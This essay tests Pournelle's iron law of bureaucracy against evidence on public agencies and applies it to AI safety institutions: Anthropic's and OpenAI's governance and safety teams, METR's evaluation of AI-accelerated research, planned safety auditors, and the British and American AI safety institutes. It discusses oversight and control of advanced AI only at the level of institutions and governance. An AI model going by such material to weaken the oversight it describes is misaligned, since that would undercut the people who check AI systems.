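# Pournelle's iron law of bureaucracy as an argument about AI safety institutions

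## What Pournelle's law says and how well it holds of bureaucracies in general

Pournelle's iron law of bureaucracy is the adage that in every bureaucracy, the people devoted to the organization itself gain and keep control over the people devoted to its goals. Jerry Pournelle (1933–2017) was an American science fiction writer and essayist, best known for his novels with Larry Niven and his long-running computer column in the magazine *Byte*. He had a doctorate in political science and worked in aerospace for Boeing, North American Rockwell and other firms before he turned to writing.

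Pournelle's own examples were schools, the American space agency and Soviet farms. Others now make the same argument, mostly without naming him, about AI safety institutions: companies founded to make AI safe, government institutes that test AI models, and regulators. The strength of that argument depends partly on how well the law holds for bureaucracies in general. Political scientists and economists have gathered some evidence on this.

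### Wording and date

The law circulates in more than one wording. On an undated page of his website, Pournelle divided the people in any bureaucracy into two groups. Goal-devoted staff work for the organization's goals. His examples are dedicated classroom teachers, many of NASA's engineers, launch technicians and scientists, and even some agricultural scientists and advisers in the Soviet collective farm administration. Organization-devoted staff work for the organization itself. He listed many school administrators, professors of education and teachers' union officials, and much of the staff at NASA headquarters. He wrote that organization-devoted staff will in every case "gain and keep control", and that they will write the rules and control promotions.

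The earliest dated wording comes from Pournelle's web journal, *Chaos Manor*, for the week of April 3–9, 2006, as reprinted in SurvivalBlog's *Editors’ Quote of the Day* (2017). The undated page may be older. The 2006 text uses only the school example, which contrasts teachers who sacrifice for children with union representatives who protect even the most incompetent teacher. Its conclusion is as sweeping as the undated page's, but it covers only control in general and the writing of rules. Only the undated page mentions promotions, the one detail in either text that suggests how a takeover might happen. John D. Cook's website gives another wording, without a source, in which people devoted to the organization's goals have less and less influence and sometimes disappear from the organization entirely.

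### How a takeover would work

Pournelle did not spell out a mechanism, but one is easy to supply. An engineer who spends the week on a faulty valve has less time to build influence inside the organization than a colleague who spends it in budget meetings, learning the procedures and making allies. If the managers who decide promotions see more of the colleague's work, or value it more, the colleague rises faster. Once enough such people reach the top, they write the rules, including those on what counts as good performance, and choose successors like themselves. Some staff devoted to the organization's goals then give up and leave, which speeds the change.

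An invented example shows how much this depends on the numbers. Suppose that 20% of recruits are organization-devoted, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that each promotion multiplies those odds by a fixed factor *r*. After *n* promotions the odds are 0.25 × *r*ⁿ. The share of organization-devoted people at each level is then:

| Factor *r* | Recruits | After 1 promotion | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
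|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | 27% | 36% | 46% | 56% |
| 1.1 | 20% | 22% | 23% | 25% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 18% | 17% | 15% | 14% |

If a fifth of recruits are organization-devoted, a factor of 1.5 makes them a majority after four promotions. A factor of 1.1 would take fifteen promotions, more levels than most organizations have. If only 5% of recruits are organization-devoted, a factor of 1.5 brings them to about 21% after four promotions. A factor below 1 makes the top of the organization more goal-devoted than the bottom. This may happen where everybody can see whether the work succeeded, such as whether a rocket flew. The mechanism therefore doesn't support the law's "in every case", only a claim about tall hierarchies that reward internal politics.

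A fixed factor is a simplification. If managers promote people like themselves, the factor grows as people devoted to the organization fill the upper ranks. But founders devoted to the goal can also promote people like themselves, so this favouritism tends to entrench whichever group reached the top first. And in many public bodies, a president or minister chooses the chiefs, rather than the insiders.

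### Related theories

The name echoes the iron law of oligarchy, proposed by the German-born sociologist Robert Michels. He studied socialist parties and trade unions and concluded in *Political Parties* (1911) that every large organization, however democratic at the start, ends up ruled by a few. Thousands of members cannot decide everything together, so they delegate. The delegates acquire skill, information and control of the party's newspapers and funds, and after a while the members can hardly replace them. Michels also thought that these leaders come to treat the organization as an end in itself, which does not follow from oligarchy alone, and on that point he anticipated Pournelle.

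In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs sorted officials into five types. Climbers want power, income and prestige, while conservers want to keep what they have. Zealots push a narrow policy, advocates fight for a wider set of functions or for their whole bureau, and statesmen care about society at large. Advocates fit badly into Pournelle's scheme, since they may defend the bureau because they believe in its work. Downs also argued that officials who no longer expect to rise tend to become conservers, so even without a contest over promotions, conservers gradually accumulate in a bureau that has stopped growing.

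William Niskanen, also an economist, proposed in 1971 that officials try to maximize their budgets. In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, Friedman explains that in this model, officials who control more money are more important. The bureau knows its true costs, but the legislature knows only how much each level of output is worth to it. So the bureau looks for the largest output whose total cost stays just below its total value to the legislature, and exaggerates the cost of anything smaller. In another invented case, an agency carries out inspections that cost $60 each. The first is worth $100, and each further one is worth $1 less than the one before. A fully informed legislature would stop at about 40, where the next inspection is worth no more than it costs. The bureau can expand to about 80, where total value and total cost are both about $4,800 and the public gets no net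 benefit.

The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy replied in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials gain little from a bigger total budget, much of which they only pass on to contractors, benefit claimants or other agencies. They would rather turn their bureau into a small unit that does interesting policy work close to ministers, and hand the routine work to others. If Dunleavy is right, self-interested officials may even shrink their own organizations. Budgets would then be a poor test of Pournelle's law, because leaders devoted to the organization might want more money or less.

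### Other ways to lose a purpose

Social scientists call it goal displacement when an organization's stated goals give way to others, such as survival, growth or following procedure. This can happen because the staff take over the organization, but outsiders can also divert it from its purpose. Critics of bureaucracy often fail to distinguish the two cases.

Regulatory capture occurs when firms control or strongly influence the agency that regulates them, so that it serves them instead of the public. George Stigler published the best-known economic version of the idea in 1971. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* distinguishes capture from Niskanen's self-serving officials, and contrasts both with the economist Clare Leaver's hypothesis that officials who worry about their careers may distort their decisions to avoid visible public criticism. When the complaints come from the regulated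 firms, the outcome could look just like capture, even though the officials are protecting their careers.

Political redirection is a change of purpose that elected leaders impose on an agency. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) cites press reports that when the first Trump administration set out to roll back environmental rules, some staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency refused to comply, some leaked documents and some left. These officials were defending the agency's earlier goals against its leaders, a conflict that Pournelle's law does not account for.

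The causes call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, civil service protection makes it harder for a president to purge staff who are devoted to the agency's goal, but also harder to remove managers who have stopped caring about it.

### How long agencies last

If people devoted to the organization always took control, and were good at looking after it, one would expect public agencies to last a very long time. For decades many scholars believed that they do, usually citing Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports his result as a loss of 15% over fifty years, while *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reports it as 27 terminations among 421 agencies.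 Both figures count the same 27 terminations, but the 15% is a share of the about 175 agencies that existed in 1923, while the 421 also includes newer agencies that existed in 1973.

Kaufman's count missed any agency that opened and closed between the two years he compared, such as one that started in 1930 and closed in 1950. He also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, which may be more likely to survive than independent ones, and he admitted that his selection leaned heavily towards continuity.

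Lewis avoided the problem by following every agency that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in its official manual, except advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies. Of these 426 agencies, 251 no longer existed at the end of 1997. The article gives this share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, which is the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

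Much depends on what counts as the death of an agency. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it vanished with all its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed. In the second case, the staff and some of the work often continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for instance, it set up the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining duties. The work outlasted the organization, which is roughly the reverse of what Pournelle predicted, though a believer in the iron law might say that the bureaucracy survived under a new name.

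The reasons agencies are terminated also bear on the law. In Lewis's statistical model, an agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office at its creation. Agencies that Congress created by statute had about half the risk of those based on executive action. Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, for example, abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which had annoyed members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices and Southern conservatives with a community survey in Mississippi. This was political redirection in its most drastic form, and the Bureau seems to have got into trouble by doing its job. The pattern was similar among British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close the agencies of earlier ministers, and agencies that missed their performance targets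 were at no higher risk than others.

Party hostility explains only part of why agencies close. Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal organizations from the first years of Roosevelt's New Deal and found that only 16 still existed in 2007. More than half had lasted twelve years or less, and a Democratic president and Congress had closed 83% of those that had closed. Some were temporary by design; the eight relief organizations, for example, lasted about eight years on average. Age also gives only limited protection. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk of closure rises at first and peaks about five years after an agency's creation, whereas Downs had argued that older bureaus are safer. They reason that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is failing, and hesitate to close it because closure is costly and hard to undo.

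This evidence weakens the belief that bureaucracies can always protect themselves. It weakens Pournelle's law less, because the law is about who controls an organization while it exists. Managers devoted to the organization itself may run an agency until Congress abolishes it, and an agency can last a century because it does its work well.

### What officials want

Evidence about motives bears more directly on Pournelle's law. Spenkuch and colleagues linked the 1997 to 2019 personnel records of nearly all US federal employees outside certain sensitive departments to voter registration files, which gave them the party affiliation of almost two million people. Political appointees, who hold about 0.24% of federal positions, were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. The party makeup of the career civil service hardly changed,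 and agreement with the party in power had no detectable effect on civil servants' careers.

They then compared the contracts of more than 15,000 procurement officers, who award and supervise government contracts, looking at how each officer's results changed under different presidents. When an officer's party was out of power, cost overruns rose by about 1% of the initial contract value, or about 6% of the average overrun. The effect came mainly from large, uncertain contracts, where an officer's effort matters most, and complex contracts also ran late more often. The officers' workload and the kinds of contract they handled did not change with the president. In a separate survey, federal employees reported more effort and a stronger sense of shared mission when their own party held the White House.

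People who cared only about the organization would have little reason to work differently because a new president had new priorities. These officers did work differently, if only slightly, so goals seem to matter to ordinary officials. But the test is indirect. Party affiliation is a rough stand-in for belief in an agency's mission, since an officer who dislikes the president's agenda may be devoted to the agency's original one. The researchers also didn't measure whether people skilled at internal politics rise faster, the factor *r* on which Pournelle's mechanism depends.

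The best-known attempt to test the law by name is a short post on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. CronoDAS (2010), in *Refuting the "iron law of bureaucracy"?*, took the law to imply that leaders of bureaucracies will seek power and influence for their organization at the expense of its goals. The post cited as counterevidence a study by Julie Dolan, a political scientist at Macalester College, who compared the spending preferences of senior US officials with those of the public. According to Government Executive's (2002) report on the study, 47% of the public wanted more spending on Social Security, compared with fewer than 10% of the officials. The officials were keener than the public to increase spending on only two of 15 programs, the environment and foreign aid. Dolan found the same restraint on most matters within the officials' own departments.

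Commenters on CronoDAS's post found several weaknesses in Dolan's evidence. Members of the public often have no idea what the government spends, so their answers make a poor baseline. The officials were telling an interviewer what they preferred, and they may act differently in a budget negotiation. One commenter brought up NASA managers, who had produced absurdly optimistic safety figures for the space shuttle before the *Challenger* disaster. Their case shows that an organization can pursue the wrong thing without asking for more money. Dolan was arguing against Niskanen, and her result seriously weakens his theory. It weakens Pournelle's law much less, because the self-interested officials Dunleavy describes would not seek large budgets either.

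### Is it a law?

In the same thread, a commenter suggested that if top officials see little need for more funds, their bureaus must be wasteful. Another, NihilCredo, answered that wanting more money and not wanting it can't both be evidence for the same thesis. The same objection applies to much of what is said about the iron law. Running an organization means spending the day on budgets, hiring and rules, so almost any director looks devoted to the organization to the people below. If being in control counts as proof of that devotion, the law is true by definition and predicts nothing. None of the studies above ran a fair test, which would assess people's motives when they join, follow their careers for ten or twenty years, and see who rises.

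Pournelle's two groups are also hard to tell apart. A head teacher who fights for the school's budget may be doing it for the children, and most people who stay in a job for long care about both the work and the organization. Pournelle's own example from 2006 has this problem. A union representative who defends a bad teacher fails the school's goal but serves the union's, which is to protect its members. Whether the representative counts as devoted to the goal depends on which organization's goal is meant.

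Taken literally, the law's phrase "in every case" means that a single bureaucracy in which people devoted to its goals kept control would refute it. Many thousands of bureaucracies have existed, and it would be strange if none qualified. The New Deal relief bodies are possible counterexamples, since an organization that closes within a decade has hardly put its own survival first. A defender could fairly reply that outsiders closed them and that nobody recorded their managers' motives, but without such records the defender also lacks evidence that the law holds in every case.

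Most people who quote the adage probably do not mean it so literally. Engineers repeat Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will, as a reminder to check, though they know that most parts work most of the time. Pournelle's law can likewise be read as describing a tendency to guard against, in which case the founders of an institution should watch who gets promoted and for what, who writes the rules, and which people are leaving. This is sensible advice, and the promotion arithmetic shows why a small bias deserves attention in a tall hierarchy. But a warning cannot support a forecast that a particular institution will lose its purpose. Such a forecast requires evidence from inside the institution that its promotions favour people devoted to the organization itself, and some reason to think that its staff, rather than the firms or politicians around it, will decide what becomes of it.

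## AI companies founded for safety and their safety teams

The clearest use of Pournelle's law by name against an AI company is a LessWrong comment about Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 to develop AI safely. The comment appears under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a late 2025 post by Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's alignment work. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger thinks current models are fairly well aligned, but that the hardest parts of the problem, such as overseeing systems smarter than people, mostly haven't arrived yet.

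The commenter quoted Pournelle and feared that staff loyal to the company itself would eventually hold more power at Anthropic than those who mainly want to create aligned AI. The commenter cited no evidence from inside the company.

### A vote by the technical staff

As a remedy, the commenter proposed that Anthropic decide in advance what it will do if alignment proves too hard, and agree on a formal procedure for putting that plan into effect. For example, the plan might take effect if a set share of the technical staff voted for it, perhaps after a week of discussion. The company would decide beforehand what should trigger that discussion. The commenter didn't specify the share or the content of the plan, though an obvious candidate for the plan is to stop training stronger models.

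A vote would avoid part of Pournelle's mechanism. If promotions favour people devoted to the organization, they will be most common at the top, but a junior researcher's vote counts as much as a vice-president's. The company still chooses the voters, though. Suppose the plan needs half the votes, and 600 of 1,000 technical staff would support it. If the company hires another 1,000 people, of whom 300 would support it, support falls to 900 out of 2,000, or 45%, and the plan fails although nobody has changed their mind. A fast-growing company that recruits for engineering skill could reduce support this way by accident. Employees who resign in protest lose their votes, and those who stay often own shares that the plan might make worthless.

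Another proposal on LessWrong would have a member of Anthropic's alignment science team report to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors to the company's board. Ideally the trust would employ this person, so that Anthropic could not fire them, and they would own no shares. The trustees would then have an independent source of information, but would still have to decide whether to act on it.

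### Anthropic's record

Anthropic has loosened or dropped several of its early promises. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed after talks with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its rivals' models. Some employees later said that holding back had been a priority at the time but never a commitment.

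The changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are easier to document. The first version, from 2023, set out the safeguards the company had to have in place before it trained or released models with certain dangerous abilities. Later versions removed a commitment to plan for pauses and a commitment to define each level of safeguards before training models of the level below. In February 2026 the company dropped its central promise to hold back whenever its safeguards were not ready, regardless of what its competitors did. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, argued that stopping would help nobody if others raced ahead. The new version relies more on regular public risk reports.

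This may well be goal displacement, but it does not look like the takeover Pournelle described. Amodei and Kaplan helped found the company and were still among its leaders when it weakened the policy. Either they have changed their minds about what safety requires, or competition has changed what they are willing to do.

Anthropic's founders expected pressure from investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that they made the company a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. They also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a special class of shares that would eventually let it elect three of the five directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose one another. Anthropic's lawyers say that the company and certain large stockholders can sue the trustees, but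 the chapter points out that stockholders have little reason to sue them for allowing something unsafe and profitable. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

In 2026 Anthropic filed to list its shares on the stock market, which raises a problem that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call amoral drift. A bidder may offer a high price for a public company, planning to raise profits by dropping its social commitments. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan may sell. Directors who want to keep control therefore drop the commitments before a bidder can. If the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, a bidder who bought every ordinary share could not replace that majority, so the trust matters more after a listing than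 before. But Hart and Zingales also attribute the drift to directors' belief that they have a duty to maximize shareholder value, and the trust can do less about that.

The most detailed outside evidence about Anthropic's candour comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Such a speed-up could lead to systems that improve faster than people can check them. Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section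 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR itself estimated that, since October 2025, scores on a broad capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It is more troubling that the public received more reassuring wording than the evaluators did. People protecting the organization might be expected to write a report that way, but they would be unlikely to show the private version to an outside critic.

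In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. Anthropic had good reason to expect more criticism, but three months later it gave METR much more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, who conducted about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work. Zvi Mowshowitz had at first been sceptical of such reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credited the August one with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose.

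METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though they were free to disclose the redactions. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable safety argument, but keeping research secret from competitors is also profitable, so the redactions reveal little about anyone's motives.

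On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock listing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and said it had not observed such a speed-up from current ones. A company that cared only about its image would have preferred to say nothing so close to a share sale, but securities law punishes companies that hide important risks from investors, and METR had just made the subject public.

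### OpenAI's teams and its board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. In July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a safety team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem.

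People inside and outside OpenAI mostly understood the 20% pledge to be for the new Superalignment team. In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. The original announcement gives some support to both readings, since OpenAI introduced the pledge together with the team but also expected many teams to contribute. By most accounts, Superalignment received far less than a fifth.

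Even on a generous reading of its promise, OpenAI could have kept its word while the share of its computing power set aside for safety shrank. Suppose that it had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, set aside 20 of them for four years, and tripled its total every year. The share for safety would fall from 20% at the start to about 7% after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three.

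In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, which had promised to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the old directors as focused on AI safety and the new ones as mostly drawn from government and the technology industry.

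Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved Superalignment and moved its remaining members to other teams. Leike wrote that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Later that year the company set up a smaller team, Mission Alignment, to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. It disbanded that team in February 2026, reassigned its members and called the change a routine reorganization. Mission Alignment did not test models or have power over releases, so its end is weaker evidence about safety at OpenAI than the end of Superalignment.

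Some of this fits Pournelle's law. Safety-minded directors lost control and safety-minded researchers left, which would make it easier for others to shape the organization. But the departures are hard to interpret without comparing them with turnover in the rest of the company. A defender of safety work at labs pointed out on LessWrong that OpenAI has had higher turnover than most companies, and not only among its safety staff.

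The revolt of November 2023 fits the iron law less well. Employees devoted to OpenAI as an organization would hardly have threatened to move to Microsoft together, since that would have left almost nothing of OpenAI. They may have been bluffing to save the company, but they also had a lot of money at stake. An investor was about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times the previous year's figure, and the firing put that sale in doubt. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers in this position "superstakeholders". They want profit as shareholders do, but unlike most shareholders, they can cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI had protected its board from pressure by investors but not by its staff or Microsoft.

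The chapter also suggests that pay could make Pournelle's two groups behave differently than expected. Employees who live on a salary want their employer to survive, so they prefer less risky choices. Employees with shares gain a lot if a gamble succeeds, so they are more willing to take one. In an AI company, people who cared only about the organization's survival might therefore be more cautious than their colleagues. The chapter considers tying shares to safety results, but somebody would have to measure those results, and shares that vest after three years do little to discourage decisions whose harm appears after ten.

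Money and competition thus explain more of what happened at OpenAI than a takeover by staff devoted to the organization itself does. They also explain what happened at Anthropic, where no such takeover is visible. If the trouble came from promotions, better promotion rules might fix it, but a company full of people devoted to safety would still need billions of dollars for computing power, and investors and suppliers would still set terms.

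### Safety without a takeover

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, has made a harsher argument that does not mention Pournelle. Ruthenis thinks safety teams, policies and good intentions influence a leading lab only when they require little sacrifice, and that the lab will bend or discard them whenever they seriously conflict with its power or its ability to advance AI. Ruthenis cites the computing power that Superalignment did not get and the changes to Anthropic's scaling policy. On this view, employees need not be cynical, because they find reasons why each decision was the responsible one, and those who find none leave.

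Unlike Pournelle's law, Ruthenis's argument does not attribute the drive for power to any particular set of people or departments. On this view, replacing the managers would change little, and even a lab whose leaders all sincerely cared about safety would behave the same way.

The argument risks being unfalsifiable, since one can say that any safety measure that survives required little sacrifice. But Ruthenis's post named outcomes that would count against it. Early in 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop limits on military uses of its models. Ruthenis would think better of the company if it kept its terms without quietly giving way later, or if it lost the partnership at great cost and still remained a leading lab. Anthropic refused, and the government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's models. Anthropic was still a leading lab in December 2026, which comes close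 to the second outcome. But the contract was worth at most $200 million, which is small compared with the company's revenue, so whether the cost was great is debatable.

The same defender of safety work at labs replied to Ruthenis that labs care more about time than resources, so researchers can get a lot of what they want. A lab hates to delay a release for a safety review, but it can give 5% of its computing power to alignment research without losing much speed. Another commenter answered that safety teams that never delay anything amount to good publicity for the lab. Both may be right, because research that never delays a release can still produce useful methods but will not stop the release of a dangerous model.

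Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, attributes the problem to the people most devoted to the goal. Ngo calls it "pessimization" when people bring about the opposite of what they want. An enemy may cause this deliberately, or people's own ideas and tools may help others with different aims. In what Ngo calls perverse pessimization, a group works against its own stated goal, for example because its members would lose standing if the problem they work on went away.

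In *What just happened?*, Ngo applies the idea to alignment research. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. This method made models far more useful. In one OpenAI test, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the work on the much larger GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models. Another project, WebGPT, attracted safety researchers because a model that could look things up might be more honest. It became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which then drew billions of dollars into the race for more powerful AI.

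Paul Christiano, who led much of the work on human feedback, replied that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good dialogue. Ngo doubts this, citing the test above. He is not certain that faster progress has been bad for the world, but concludes that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power.

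If this history is broadly right, it fits Pournelle's law poorly. Ngo thinks that alignment researchers consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any other group of similar size. They were devoted to the goal, and several had real influence, yet they still helped to speed up what they feared. The natural remedy for Pournelle's law is to put such people in charge, but here that might have made things worse.

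*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* replies that none of this needs a special concept. Campaigners take on strong opponents and often lose. They also make mistakes, which do more damage when opponents can exploit them, and opportunists use any popular cause for their own ends. Some people heard the message that AI would be enormously important and ignored the warning about its risks. The post also argues that a movement should be compared with whatever would have existed in its place, and that without the AI safety community, optimists who hardly noticed the risks would probably have dominated the field.

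In the comments, Ngo agreed that the concept could demoralize people who try to do something difficult, and that nobody should rely on it to decide what to do. Ngo still hopes to describe the mechanisms more precisely, and said that failure to do so should count significantly against the idea.

The reply's standard of comparison also helps in judging the labs. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing tests for dangerous capabilities, when Anthropic and OpenAI regularly published such tests. So a lab can drift far from its founding promises and still do more for safety than a competitor that promised little.

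### The teams and auditors due by December 31, 2026

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed that by December 31 each will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Alina Maria Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

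If Pournelle's law holds, people who care about safety would do the teams' early work, but people who are good at keeping other departments happy would end up running them. The teams would then produce more paperwork and fewer objections. But a new team has few levels of management, so internal promotions can't change its character much. The greater danger is that executives outside the team choose its head. The signs to watch are whether the head can take a complaint straight to the board and what happens to the career of the first head who delays an important release.

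Pournelle's law barely applies to the auditors, who do not work their way up inside the company. Their weakness is that the company they judge will choose and presumably pay them. METR took no money from Anthropic and could disclose that the company had redacted evidence, but the announced commitments do not guarantee either condition.

Comparing the six companies is also a rough way to test the explanations. If Pournelle is right, all the safety teams should gradually lose their purpose, whatever their companies sell. If money and competition matter more, the teams should weaken fastest where a bad finding would delay a valuable model. In that case, Nvidia's team should weaken more slowly than those at OpenAI and Anthropic, because Nvidia earns most of its money from chips.

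## Government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. Such institutes test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without the power to forbid anything. Politicians have since removed "safety" from both names, so the institutes look like natural candidates for Pournelle's law.

If Pournelle's law holds for the British and American institutes, the researchers who came to measure dangerous abilities should gradually lose control to administrators. The administrators would then seek bigger budgets and a permanent place in government, and avoid findings that annoy the people who can grant them. No commentator seems to have applied the law by name to either institute. The general charge that bureaus try to grow comes from Niskanen, who made it half a century before either institute existed.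 When Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, overhauled the American institute in 2025, he complained about censorship and regulation, not self-serving officials.

Both institutes are also too young to test the law well. A researcher who joined at the start may have been promoted once by now, and in the invented example earlier, a single promotion changed the mix of people only modestly. So an institute that still does its job after three years is weak evidence against the law, and one that has changed completely by then probably changed for some other reason.

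### Britain

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which it later named the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly called for a slower race towards "God-like AI", chaired it. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that the institute's task was to minimise surprise to Britain and humanity from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would test models, do basic safety research and share what they learned, but leave regulation to others. Their subjects included weapons, cyberattacks, social harms and loss of human control.

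Labour won the July 2024 election. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. DSIT (2025) called the change a "reset" in its press release. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would gain a team on criminal misuse that worked with the Home Office.

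UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that Kyle also promised the institute's work "won't change". That promise is hard to reconcile with a reset. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, interpreted the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI.

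The institute's remit kept more of its original content than the new name suggests. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle told Parliament in a written statement that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from criminals who misuse them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with both (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In October 2025, a minister was asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory powers. The minister still listed autonomous systems among the institute's subjects, and replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). An institute trying to expand would want such powers, but there is no public sign that its leaders asked for them.

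The budget has grown. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), implies that the institute's annual budget was about $80 million, so the new money equals roughly two years of spending. The increase fits the law's prediction about budgets, but it would also make sense if the government had become more worried about AI. Knowing who first proposed the increase would help decide between these explanations, but the announcement doesn't make that clear.

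Researchers still hold senior posts. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led safety-related teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking his first government job. Jade Leung, who helped to build the institute, gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 but stayed on as vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) cites personal circumstances for the change. One such departure is no evidence that administrators are taking over, but it will look more significant if the next technology chief is a career administrator.

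The staff also still publish research. One recent study on the AI Security Institute's website compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of the leading closed models. It found that the open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Another study, on how chatbots persuade people, appeared in *Science*. Persuasion is closer to the social harms in the 2023 plan than to weapons or hacking, so the researchers seem to have kept some freedom to choose their topics.

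In September 2026, the chair of the House of Commons business committee, Byrne (2026), complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet, and had then offered a date when members would be away. This is closer to the popular picture of a bureaucracy. Administrators who felt secure might behave this way, but so might research staff who were busy testing models and neglected their letters.

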